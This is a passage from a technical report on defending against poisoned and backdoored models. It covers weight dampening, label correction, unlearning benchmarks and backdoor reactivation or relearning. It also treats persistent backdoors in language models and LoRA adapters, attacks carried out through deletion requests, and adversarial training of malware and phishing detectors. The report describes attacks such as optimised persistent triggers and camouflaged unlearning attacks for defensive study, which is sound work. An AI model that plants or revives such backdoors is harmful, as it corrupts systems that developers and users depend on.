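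Schoepf and colleagues had much more success with dampening, even when they knew of only some of the poisoned data. Their version, Potion, estimates each weight's importance from the size of the model's output instead of its loss. This produces fewer extreme values, so Potion shrinks fewer of the wrong weights when its estimates are off.

Potion also searches for the threshold $\alpha$ automatically. It starts with a threshold so high that few weights change, then gradually lowers it. It stops once the model assigns the attacker's label to the known poisoned images only a fifth as often as before. It doesn't aim for zero because about a tenth of those images really did belong to the attacker's chosen class, and only a damaged model would get those wrong.

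The table shows how well Potion restored correct answers on images with the trigger. A score of 100% means the repaired model did as well as one retrained without any poison. Except in the second row, each figure is an average over cases in which the researchers knew between 10% and 100% of the poison. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Attack | Before repair | After Potion | Clean accuracy lost |
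|---|---|---|---|
| White pixels, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 18.2% | 93.7% | 1.4 points |
| The same, with one poisoned image known | 18.2% | 68.0% | 1.3 points |
| Patch in a random corner, Imagenette | 56.3% | 97.7% | 1.6 points |
| Faint wave over the whole image, Imagenette | 14.3% | 80.8% | 2.1 points |
| White pixels, ImageNet | 11.0% | 70.8% | 0.4 points |

On the CIFAR images, ordinary dampening scored 83.4% and lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. It had no effect when the researchers knew of only one poisoned image. Potion took about 11 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 141 seconds for retraining.

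Pawelczyk and colleagues, by contrast, tried dampening against Gaussian poison with a complete list of the poisoned data, and it failed at every setting they tested. They attribute the difference to their attacks being more adversarial. A fixed patch with a false label gives the model one simple rule, which a small number of weights can probably store, whereas noise that differs from image to image provides no such compact rule. This would also explain why the faint wave, which blends into the picture, was harder to remove than the patch.

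The malware company couldn't use Potion unchanged. Potion's search stops when the model no longer assigns the attacker's label to the poisoned examples, but the company's 500 poisoned files are correctly labeled, and a repaired classifier should still classify them as harmless. The search would therefore continue until it damaged the model. The company would need a different stopping criterion, such as one based on the attack success rate on malware to which it has added the trigger.

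### Correcting false labels

When the attacker has only changed labels, the developer can correct the model along with the data. Warnecke and colleagues do this in a single calculated step. Let $z$ be an example with the false label and $\tilde z$ the same example with the right one. Their simpler, first-order update is

$$\theta' = \theta - \tau \Big( \sum_{\tilde z} \nabla_\theta \ell(\tilde z, \theta) - \sum_{z} \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta) \Big)$$

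where $\tau$ is now a small step size. The update lowers the loss on the corrected examples and raises it on the false ones. A second-order version also takes account of how the loss curves around the current weights.

They tested both updates on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 87% accuracy, after swapping labels between pairs of classes such as cats and trucks. The attack lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average. With 2,500 swapped labels, both updates came close to restoring the original accuracy. With 10,000, a fifth of the training set, neither repaired the damage sufficiently. The simpler update took about 10 seconds and the second-order update took 21 seconds, while retraining took over 15 minutes. Scaling up the network from 1.8 million to 42 million weights made little difference to accuracy.

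One epoch of ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected labels worked about as well as the simpler update and took about as long. Fine-tuning evidently works much better when the data includes the poisoned examples with correct labels than when the developer deletes them. For the malware company, marked malware with correct labels would serve the same purpose.

### How far results carry over from one attack to another

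*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) provides a common test bed for 23 methods, including full retraining, and tests most of them against two attacks on CIFAR-10. Each method had the complete list of poisoned examples and used the settings from its original publication.

For the backdoor, the researchers added a four-by-four-pixel patch to 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set, and gave them all the same false label. Most methods lowered the attack success rate and kept accuracy high. Five did not, and four of those came from a 2023 machine unlearning competition. One of the four preserved accuracy but left an attack success rate of 35%. The fifth method, L-CODEC, left the model assigning nearly every image to the attacker's class.

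Two of the methods that failed against the backdoor were among the most effective at repairing a model trained with 2,500 swapped labels. Several others restored accuracy on test images, but the model still gave the poisoned training images their false labels. Dampening stopped the model from giving those false labels but reduced its test accuracy. With 5,000 swapped labels, at least one method that had preserved accuracy no longer did.

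These backdoor results are much more encouraging than those for targeted poison in ResNet-18, although both teams used the same type of network and the same images. A visible patch with a false label is an easy case, as Potion's results also suggest. Li and colleagues also did not give each method the same computing budget in the MUBox tests.

Most methods still took far less time than retraining. In the researchers' test of forgetting 1,000 ordinary images, dampening took 0.8% as long as retraining and SCRUB took 3%, but L-CODEC took eight times as long. Published running times usually leave out the search for good settings, which an operator has to repeat for each new model.

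### When a cheap repair is defensible

An operator should first check how much retraining would cost. Many organisations fine-tune somebody else's language model, and if the poison was in their own fine-tuning data, they can return to the original model and fine-tune it again. That would have been sensible for the GPT-2 model fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews. Repairs that avoid full retraining are worth considering mainly when the poison was in the data for the expensive original training run, or when the data no longer exists.

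The case for repairing a model without full retraining is strongest when a backdoor's trigger is known, because the operator can measure the attack success rate on fresh inputs and reject the repair if the rate stays above its baseline. For the malware company, fine-tuning on malware that carries the trigger would be a reasonable stopgap while it traces the rest of the poison and trains a new classifier. It should also check for false alarms, particularly on harmless programs that share the trigger's properties.

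Dampening can be a better choice than retraining when the search has found only a small part of the poison and the trigger is simple. Retraining on the remaining data would probably restore the backdoor, while Potion removed most of it in the tests on small images. An operator who has the time and compute for both should compare them on the same attack inputs. Correcting a modest number of false labels is also low-risk, because both the damage and the repair show up in ordinary accuracy.

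Repair without full retraining is hardest to justify for targeted poison. The operator may know of only one misclassified file, and a repair can change the model's verdict on that file by chance without affecting the attacker's other targets. The tests on ResNet-18 give little reason to expect a low-compute method to work here. The same caution applies when the operator suspects there are more triggers but hasn't found them, or has promised a customer that particular data no longer influences the model. Retraining is justified in these cases, unless the list of poison is too incomplete for retraining to work either. Even a repair that passes every test may not last once the model resumes training.

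## Whether removed poisoning comes back

A repaired model can pass its tests and become dangerous again months later. The attacker may find an altered version of the trigger that still works. The model may relearn the backdoor from a few new poisoned examples at its next update. The attacker may also exploit the repair process by requesting the deletion of data whose removal activates hidden poison. If nobody found the backdoor, ordinary updates may or may not gradually remove it.

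### Altered triggers

A backdoor is dormant if its trigger no longer works but much of what the model learned about the trigger is still in the weights. To measure this, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, pick out the neurons that respond most to the trigger. They compare the activations of these neurons in the compromised model $A$, the repaired model $D$ and a never-poisoned model $C$. If $S^{(l)}$ is the similarity between two models in layer $l$, their "backdoor existence coefficient" over $N$ layers is

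$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A} - S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{1 - S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

The coefficient is 1 for the compromised model and 0 for the never-poisoned one. One repair, which restarts the network's final layers from fresh weights, cut attack success to 2.4% on average but left the coefficient notably high. Operators can rarely calculate the coefficient because doing so requires a never-poisoned model, and an operator who had one could use it instead of the repaired model.

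The researchers then tried to reactivate the dormant backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers, covering seven attacks and six repair methods. They searched for a small change to each trigger that would make it work again, altering no pixel by more than 5% of its range. An attacker who could read the weights raised the average attack success rate from 17% to 94%. An attacker who could only send images and see the model's scores, with up to 10,000 queries per image, reached 60%. Some of the backdoors hardly needed reactivating, because Neural Cleanse had left four of the seven working at least 97% of the time.

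The same search also fooled models that had no backdoor to wake. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Models attacked | Attacker's access | Never poisoned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Reads the weights | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Queries only | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet | Reads the weights | 39.8% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet | Queries only | 14.0% | 40.8% |

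On CIFAR-10, most of the attack's success looks like plain evasion, with the altered trigger working as an adversarial example. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so steering an image into one particular class by evasion alone is harder, and what remained of the backdoor clearly helped the attacker there.

An attacker may be able to reactivate a backdoor without access to the repaired model. Zhu, Liang and Wu applied three repairs to their own copies of a compromised model, altered the trigger until it worked on those copies, and then tried it on models that had undergone other repairs. The average success rate was at least 70% for every repair. The attacker does need a copy of the compromised model, or a very similar one, which a supplier who planted the backdoor would have.

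They propose no new repair, but they tested adding random noise to every incoming image. At the highest noise setting, the attack still succeeded 57% to 75% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell to 70% or less.

### Relearning from a few new examples

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly a repaired model relearns its backdoor. They applied five repairs to models with four different backdoors, then trained each repaired model for five more epochs on 1,000 images. Between 1 and 10 of these images were poisoned, depending on the attack.

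In ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, every repair had brought attack success below 6%. After the extra training, it rose to between 55% and 100% for all repairs but one, while never-poisoned models given the same training stayed at 8% or less. The exception was training on the real trigger with correct labels, which kept attack success below 5%. The other repairs did better in a few cases on larger networks. For example, one kept the patch backdoor's success rate to 18% in a ResNet-50.

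The researchers deliberately limited the poison to five patched images. They report that ten would also have significantly raised attack success in a never-poisoned model. The test therefore shows that repaired models relearn a backdoor faster than never-poisoned models learn one, though any model will learn a backdoor if the attacker supplies enough poison.

This "retuning attack" requires changing the model's weights, which the researchers consider unrealistic for an outsider. But the malware-detection company itself changes the weights at every update, using files from strangers. If it fine-tunes its repaired classifier each month on a few thousand new files, an attacker who can still upload to the feed could supply the few poisoned ones.

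Min and colleagues also turned retuning into an attack on the input by training a small network to alter each image so that the repaired model would respond as the retuned model does. This raised attack success on repaired models by 66 percentage points on average but had little effect on never-poisoned ones, so it is better evidence of a surviving backdoor than the altered triggers on CIFAR-10. They describe the attack as requiring only queries, but their calculation uses the outputs of a retuned copy of the repaired model, and making that copy requires the weights or a close substitute. When they used alterations made for one repair against others, success averaged 32%.

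### A proposed fix and its retest

To find out why most repairs failed, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the compromised model, $W_0$, with those of the repaired model, $W_1$:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

For most repairs, attack success rose above 20% once the compromised model made up more than half of the mixture. For the repair that used the real trigger, attack success was still 2% or less at that point and rose only when the compromised model's share passed 80%. The ordinary repairs had apparently stopped as soon as the trigger failed, leaving the weights close to those of a model with a working backdoor.

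Their fix, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), moves the weights further away. At each step, the developer goes a distance $\rho$ from the current weights $W$ back towards the compromised ones, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to $W$:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W\rVert}\right)$$

The backdoor is stronger at the shifted point than at $W$, so the gradient keeps pushing against it even after the trigger has stopped working at $W$. The training data consists of clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger, all correctly labelled. In the original tests on CIFAR-10, attack success after retuning averaged 5% or less, and the repair lowered clean accuracy by about two points. On Tiny ImageNet, the average attack success was 7.5% and the average drop in clean accuracy was nearly five points.

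PAM has since done much worse in tests by other researchers. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 against ten attacks, including several designed to blend in with ordinary features. The table shows average attack success before and after retuning.

| Repair | Four attacks (2024) | Ten attacks (2026) |
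|---|---|---|
| Real trigger with correct labels | 1.3% → 2.2% | 0.4% → 10.0% |
| Pruning (ANP) | 1.5% → 83.9% | 17.1% → 51.4% |
| Trigger reconstruction (BTI-DBF) | 1.5% → 92.1% | 25.5% → 68.3% |
| PAM | 2.2% → 4.6% | 12.9% → 45.2% |
| BI-BAU, untargeted version | not tested | 3.9% → 12.5% |

Zhu, Wei and colleagues attribute PAM's failure to its dependence on a reconstructed trigger, which is unreliable when the backdoor overlaps with features of clean images. That can't be the whole explanation, because PAM also failed against the simple patch, with attack success of 58% after retuning, compared with 4% in the original paper. The settings may also matter. In 2024 the researchers used a larger $\rho$ for some attacks than for others, and a defender who doesn't know the attack has only clean accuracy to guide the choice of $\rho$.

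BI-BAU, the new method in the last row, trains the model on adversarial examples built to resemble the backdoor. It did best of the repairs that don't need the real trigger, but its inventors ran the comparison, and it lowered clean accuracy from 90% to 84%. Even repair with the real trigger didn't stop every attack from coming back. Refool returned to 71%, which accounts for most of the 10% average.

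### The same test on language models

Many developers customise a language model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a model that otherwise stays fixed. Someone who downloads a poisoned adapter can try to remove the backdoor by deleting the direction in the weights that responds most to the trigger. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, found that this reduced attack success from 60% to zero in seconds. But after they trained the repaired adapters on five poisoned examples for one epoch, most of the repairs they tested had attack success rates between 92% and 100%.

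Attack success on the clean base model was still 0% after one epoch, but it also reached 100% after the second. A repair that removed every trace of the backdoor would therefore have delayed the attacker by one epoch. Fu and Gao propose a repair that deletes more directions and replaces them with components from a harmless adapter. In tests with 50 prompts on small models, attack success after this repair stayed near zero after the first epoch and rose to 43% after the second.

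For the malware company, this makes the choice of repair less important than closing the route the poison took.

### Backdoors that survive ordinary training

Suppose nobody has found the backdoor and the owner simply continues to train the model on clean data. If $g_c$ is the gradient of the loss on clean data and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on the attacker's examples, one small training step changes the attacker's loss by roughly

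$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta - \eta g_c) - \mathcal{L}_b(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\langle g_b, g_c\rangle$$

When the gradients point in opposite directions, clean training erodes the backdoor. When they point the same way, it reinforces the backdoor.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack based on this, called P-Trojan. Before releasing a poisoned language model, the attacker searches for trigger words that align the two gradients. With an ordinary trigger, the cosine between them was 0.20, and fine-tuning on clean film reviews reduced attack success from 100% to 70%. With the optimised trigger, the cosine was 0.60 and attack success stayed at 100%. The approximation above doesn't fully explain these results, since even a cosine of 0.20 should have helped the backdoor slightly.

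In the main experiments, models were fine-tuned first on clean examples of the task the attacker had targeted, then on unrelated tasks. Earlier backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effect, while P-Trojan kept over 99%. The attacker didn't need to know which tasks would follow. Techniques that stop a model from forgetting old skills, such as mixing in earlier data or freezing some weights, made the backdoor more persistent. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) describes the same dilemma for models that learn a series of tasks, where preserving what a model has learned can also preserve its backdoor.

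A backdoor can also survive clean training if its trigger already appears in clean data. Distillation on clean data usually removes a backdoor, because the smaller model is never shown the trigger. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) look for patterns that are common in ordinary images and change only the labels of images that have them. The clean images used for distillation then contain the trigger, and the smaller model learns the original model's response to it. Attack success stayed above 96%.

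Attackers can also plant a backdoor that only becomes usable after further training. Yao and colleagues described these latent backdoors in 2019. The attacker poisons a general-purpose model so that the trigger produces the same internal representation as a class the model doesn't yet have. A customer who later adds that class while keeping the early layers fixed unknowingly completes the backdoor. Souly and colleagues review studies with conflicting results on whether safety training removes backdoors from language models poisoned during their original training.

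Recovery is easier in federated learning, because honest updates tend to overwrite a backdoor once the malicious participants leave. Attackers can slow this down by changing mainly the weights that honest updates hardly touch. In *Neurotoxin* (2022), Zhang, Panda and colleagues found that this roughly doubled how long the backdoor lasted.

*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) has the longest follow-up, measured in epochs, of the recent tests described here. The researchers put a backdoor into a retriever, the component that finds documents for a chatbot or search agent. On one set of questions, the trigger cut the system's score from 54 to 26. They then trained the retriever on 27,500 clean examples for 5 to 30 epochs, but the system still scored much lower on triggered questions than on ordinary ones. They also planted a second backdoor and removed it, hoping to remove the first with it, but only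 the second disappeared.

Thirty epochs on one dataset is still a narrow test. P-Trojan went through two rounds of fine-tuning, and Souly and colleagues' poisoned Pythia models were trained for at least 1,700 further steps. None of these experiments followed a model through months of product updates, with new data and changing settings, so an operator can't assume that a backdoor will fade on any particular schedule.

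### Attacks through deletion requests

Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) let people have their data deleted, and regulators may also expect companies to remove that data's influence from trained models. Services that learn from users' photographs or messages therefore have to accept deletion requests from strangers, some of whom may be attackers.

In a camouflaged attack, the attacker contributes poisoned examples $P$ along with other examples $K$ that cancel their effect. The model behaves normally, so tests find nothing wrong. The attacker then asks the company to delete $K$. If the rest of the training data is $C$ and the training algorithm is $A$, perfect unlearning produces

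$$A\big((C \cup P \cup K) \setminus K\big) = A(C \cup P)$$

which is a poisoned model. Full retraining gives no protection here, because the company has removed exactly what the attacker wanted removed.

The examples in $K$ may look odd enough for a filter to catch. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes an attack called UNCLEAN that avoids this, because the attacker requests the deletion of unaltered images only. During training, the attacker adds a faint signal to correctly labelled images from several classes, so the model links the signal only weakly to the attacker's target class. Unlearning the clean images from the other classes then shifts the model's response to the signal towards the target class. The attack assumes that the model will misclassify the deleted images afterwards. A model retrained without them would usually still classify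 such images correctly, so UNCLEAN may depend partly on unlearning methods that remove too much.

A deletion request can also destroy evidence. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a backdoor that the attacker can switch off after use by requesting the deletion of a few of the poisoned examples. An investigator would later find a model that ignores the trigger and a training set that is missing some of the poisoned examples.

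Other attackers may simply want to make unlearning expensive. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, attack a method for linear models that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The method makes a quick approximate update $\Delta\theta$ for each deletion and keeps a running limit $\beta$ on the accumulated error:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \gamma\, \lVert X\rVert_2\, \lVert \Delta\theta\rVert_2\, \lVert X\Delta\theta\rVert_2$$

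Here $X$ is the remaining data and $\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the loss function. When $\beta$ passes a threshold, the method retrains from scratch, which takes about a thousand times as long as a quick update. The attacker makes small changes to their own training examples so that deleting them increases $\beta$ as much as possible. The guarantee still holds, but the owner loses the time savings that unlearning was meant to provide.

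### Checks on deletion requests

Screening the data in a deletion request for anomalies helps only against attackers who ask to delete altered examples. Arazzi and colleagues believe that no defence can fully prevent an attack that asks to delete only clean ones. The poison is then in the remaining data, so the company should search there, starting with everything else from the same account. It could also delete everything from that account, which would remove $P$ along with $K$ unless the attacker had submitted them from different accounts.

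After a model has unlearned something, the company should test it as a new version before release. Comparing its predictions with the previous version's on the same inputs may reveal a class that has suddenly become more common, but it won't reveal a trigger that is absent from those inputs. Where the law permits, the company should keep the earlier weights and a record of who asked to delete which data. A deletion request that arrives shortly after an incident is worth investigating.

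The amount of computation that deletion requests require is easier to control. The company can limit how many requests it accepts from one account, or collect requests and retrain once for the whole batch, so that a maliciously crafted example takes no more computation to remove than any other. It can't delay the requests for long, though, because the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay".

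## Adversarial retraining of classifiers after evasion

Suppose the malware company had instead found that copies of the classifier trained with and without each suspect source all made the same mistake, and that the misclassified file was known ransomware with a lot of harmless code appended. The training data would then be sound, so the company would turn to adversarial retraining.

### The objective

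Ordinary training makes the average loss small on the examples as they are. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

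Here $x$ is an input with the correct label $y$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution these pairs come from. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution, which in practice is the average over the training set. The attacker's change to the input is $\delta$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The loss of a model with weights $\theta$ is $L$.

The inner maximisation is the attacker's task of finding the permitted change that most damages the current model. The outer minimisation is the developer's task of finding weights that keep even this damage small.

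For images, $\mathcal{S}$ usually contains every change that alters each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. For the malware company, it might contain every way of appending up to 100 kilobytes of harmless code. If the loss is small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, none of them can fool the model on that example. The objective gives no assurance about changes outside $\mathcal{S}$, so the choice of $\mathcal{S}$ largely determines which attacks the retrained model can resist.

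### One training step by hand

A classifier with two features can show the mechanism. It computes the score $w \cdot x$ with weights $w = (2, -1)$ and calls a file malicious if the score is positive. The input $x = (0.5,\, 0.4)$ is malware, with label $+1$. Its score is $2 \times 0.5 - 0.4 = 0.6$, so the classifier classifies it correctly.

The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.25. To lower the score, the attacker reduces the first feature, which has a positive weight, and increases the second, which has a negative one. The altered input is $x' = (0.25,\, 0.65)$, and its score is

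$$2 \times 0.25 - 0.65 = -0.15$$

The malware now passes as harmless.

The developer trains on $x'$ with its correct label. The hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y\, w \cdot x')$, reaches zero only when the score is right by a margin of at least 1. Here it is 1.15, and one gradient step of size 1 simply adds the altered input to the weights:

$$(2,\, -1) + (0.25,\, 0.65) = (2.25,\, -0.35)$$

The unaltered malware now scores 0.985. The attacker can lower this by at most $0.25 \times (2.25 + 0.35) = 0.65$, to 0.335, so the attack fails.

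An ordinary step on the unaltered input would have given weights of $(2.5,\, -0.6)$ and a worst-case score of 0.235, which also defeats this attack. However, the attacker can shift the score by up to 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The ordinary step would have made the classifier more sensitive by raising that sum from 3 to 3.1, whereas the adversarial step lowered it to 2.6.

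### Searching for the worst change in a neural network

In a linear classifier, the developer can read the worst change from the signs of the weights. A neural network has no equivalent formula, so the developer has to search for the worst change. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows for each training example.

1. Start from a random point within the permitted range around $x$.
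2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how raising or lowering each feature would affect the loss.
3. Move every feature by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Bring any feature that has left the permitted range back to its edge.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then update the model's weights on the result, using the correct label.

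Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\, \text{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection back into the permitted range and sgn keeps only the sign of each entry. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let the attack change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels and took seven steps of 2 levels each.

A search like this could get stuck and miss a much worse change nearby. To check, the researchers started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them. The researchers concluded that one random start per example is enough in training, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD.

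The fast gradient sign method searches for adversarial examples with less computation than projected gradient descent (PGD) because it takes one large step instead of several small ones. When the permitted changes were large, networks trained on its output learned to handle only that narrow set of examples and showed no resistance to PGD.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed a widely used variant called TRADES in 2019. It separates the two things the developer wants:

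$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \text{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\Vert\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs. In the second, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's class probabilities move when the attacker alters the input. The developer chooses $\beta$, and a larger value gives more weight to stability and less to clean accuracy. The method's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.9% on clean inputs and 56.6% against a 20-step attack.

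### Captured attack inputs and fresh ones

After an incident, a developer can add the attacker's files to the training set with the right label and retrain, but this shortcut can go wrong, as the two-feature example shows. Suppose the developer continues training on the same captured input $(0.25,\, 0.65)$. After two more steps, the weights are $(2.75,\, 0.95)$. The captured input now scores 1.305, so its loss is zero and training stops.

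However, the second weight changed sign during training, so the attacker now does best by lowering both features. This gives $(0.25,\, 0.15)$ and a score of only 0.83. A developer who had recalculated the worst change before every step would have found this input and kept training. The attack fails either way in this small example. But a neural network has millions of weights, and the worst change can shift with every update, so the gap between the captured input and the real worst case can be large.

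The malware-detection company might capture 40 padded files that all contain code from the same free text editor. A classifier trained on them could learn to treat this editor's code as a sign of malware. It would then catch all 40 files, miss the same malware padded with code from a calculator, and perhaps block the text editor. Training on fresh examples means taking malware from the whole training set and, at each stage, searching for the padding that best fools the current version of the classifier. The company should pad some harmless programs too, or the classifier may learn that padding means malware.

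Malware researchers took some time to adopt this approach. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) notes that earlier studies had only retrained on adversarial examples, and presents its method as the first to generate working examples during training.

Captured files are still the best evidence of what belongs in $\mathcal{S}$. The company should also keep some of them out of training. If it trains on all 40, it can't use them to test whether the new classifier recognises the trick or only those files.

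### What the attackers of a phishing detector did

Academic studies mostly choose $\mathcal{S}$ for mathematical convenience. Vassilev and colleagues describe a phishing-page detector whose attackers cropped, masked or blurred images. A limit of 8 brightness levels per pixel doesn't include any of these changes. Cropping a page moves its logo, which can change thousands of pixels from black to white. A detector hardened with PGD at that limit would probably gain little protection against cropping.

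The objective can accommodate such changes. The developer replaces the small addition $\delta$ with a transformation $T$ from a list $\mathcal{T}$ of things attackers do:

$$\max_{T\in\mathcal{T}} L(\theta,\, T(x),\, y)$$

For every phishing page in the training set, the developer could try ten random combinations of crop, mask and blur, and train on the one that the current model handles worst. This method needs no gradient with respect to the image, so it also works for software that the developer can run but not differentiate.

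Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) also describe the case in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched a public database of AI incidents for attacks that used adversarial examples or calculated gradients, and found none. They also obtained data from a security company whose detector had been uncertain about some 9,000 pages in July 2022 (Vassilev and colleagues give 4,600). Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training set, and the evasive ones used tricks that had been known for decades.

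The researchers examined only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, because those went to human analysts. A gradient-based attack can make the detector give a wrong answer with high confidence, and pages from such an attack would never have reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot prove what real attackers do. Neither account reports that anyone retrained the detector on the evasive pages, so it is unknown how well retraining would have worked. Apruzzese and colleagues have published screenshots of 100 of the pages, which other developers could use as test cases.

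Skilled attackers can also evade a black-box model without using gradients. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608. Both relied entirely on their knowledge of the field. An operator should therefore first use the incident report to identify which changes were easy for the attacker to make, then add gradient-based attacks to prepare for possible later attackers.

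### What robustness costs

The clearest drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy on unaltered images. The larger of the two networks that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 classified 95.2% of these images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The table gives the adversarially trained network's accuracy against several attacks with the same limit of 8 brightness levels.

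| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps (the attack used in training) | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made against a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made against an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

The method did far better on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An ordinarily trained network was 99.2% accurate on unaltered digits, but a one-step attack cut its accuracy to 6.4%. The adversarially trained network was 98.8% accurate on unaltered digits and 89.3% accurate against the strongest attack tested. Because the digits are simple shapes on a plain background, the MNIST results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on harder tasks.

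Robustness also requires a larger model. Very small networks trained against PGD on MNIST gave every digit the same label, although ordinary training could have made them accurate. A company that runs a small classifier on customers' phones may be unable to harden it without making it larger.

Each inner step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary update of the weights. With $K$ inner steps, training takes roughly $K+1$ times as long as ordinary training, so the seven-step attack makes it about eight times as long. This assumes that altering an input is quick, as it is for images.

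Adversarial training also overfits in a way that ordinary training of neural networks mostly doesn't. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in 2020, on four image datasets, that robust accuracy on unseen images peaks partway through training, shortly after the developer first lowers the learning rate. It then falls by several percentage points while robust accuracy on the training images continues to rise. Stopping plain PGD training at the peak matched nearly all the gains that newer methods, including TRADES, had claimed over it. A developer should therefore attack a separate validation set after each epoch and keep the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy, because clean accuracy won't reveal the decline.

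Results on CIFAR-10 have improved a great deal since 2017. RobustBench, a public ranking that Croce and colleagues started in 2020, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% robust accuracy and 94% clean accuracy at the same limit of 8 brightness levels. Amini and colleagues then raised robust accuracy to about 75% by adjusting the trained model. Most of the progress came from larger networks and millions of artificial training images.

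Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted scaling laws, which predict robust accuracy from the size of the model and the amount and quality of its data. Predicted accuracy levels off near 90%, and getting much closer to that limit would take an impractical amount of computation. They estimate that people would do no better on the same altered images, because some attacks change an image so much that its original label is no longer correct. These results come from specialists with large budgets working on images of 32 by 32 pixels, so a company hardening its own classifier after an incident should expect lower robust accuracy.

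### Hardening malware classifiers

A malware author can't slightly change every byte of a program without breaking it. Lucas, Pai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, therefore used three attacks that alter a Windows program without changing what it does. Displacement moves instructions elsewhere in the file and fills the gaps with code that has no effect. In-place replacement swaps instructions for equivalent ones. The third attack, named after Kreuk, adds bytes that the program never executes and is the closest to the padding in the running example.

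The attacks targeted neural networks that read a program's raw bytes, and the attacker had full knowledge of the network. The table shows how often each attack succeeded before and after the network trained on that type of attack.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 90% | 5% |
| In-place replacement | 26% | 6% |
| Added bytes (Kreuk) | 84% | 30% |

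These are large improvements, though nearly a third of the padded malware in the last row still evaded the classifier. An earlier study had found that blanking out everything the program doesn't execute, before the classifier reads the file, also helps against that attack. This stops helping once the attacker disguises the padding as executable code.

When the researchers trained on programs altered by the same kinds of transformation, but chosen at random rather than to fool the model, the attacks worked as before. Searching for damaging changes evidently matters more than variety. But the search doesn't have to be as thorough as the attacker's, because training on weaker versions of the attacks, which need less computation, still produced robust classifiers in most cases. Mądry and colleagues are stricter and recommend training against the strongest attack possible.

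Even with faster attacks, computation was the main obstacle. Creating one adversarial example took between 30 seconds and a few hours, because the software had to disassemble the program and check each function in turn. One epoch would have taken several months on a single machine. Lucas and colleagues cut this to between one and ten days by running more than 140 worker processes on thirteen servers. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a much faster method.

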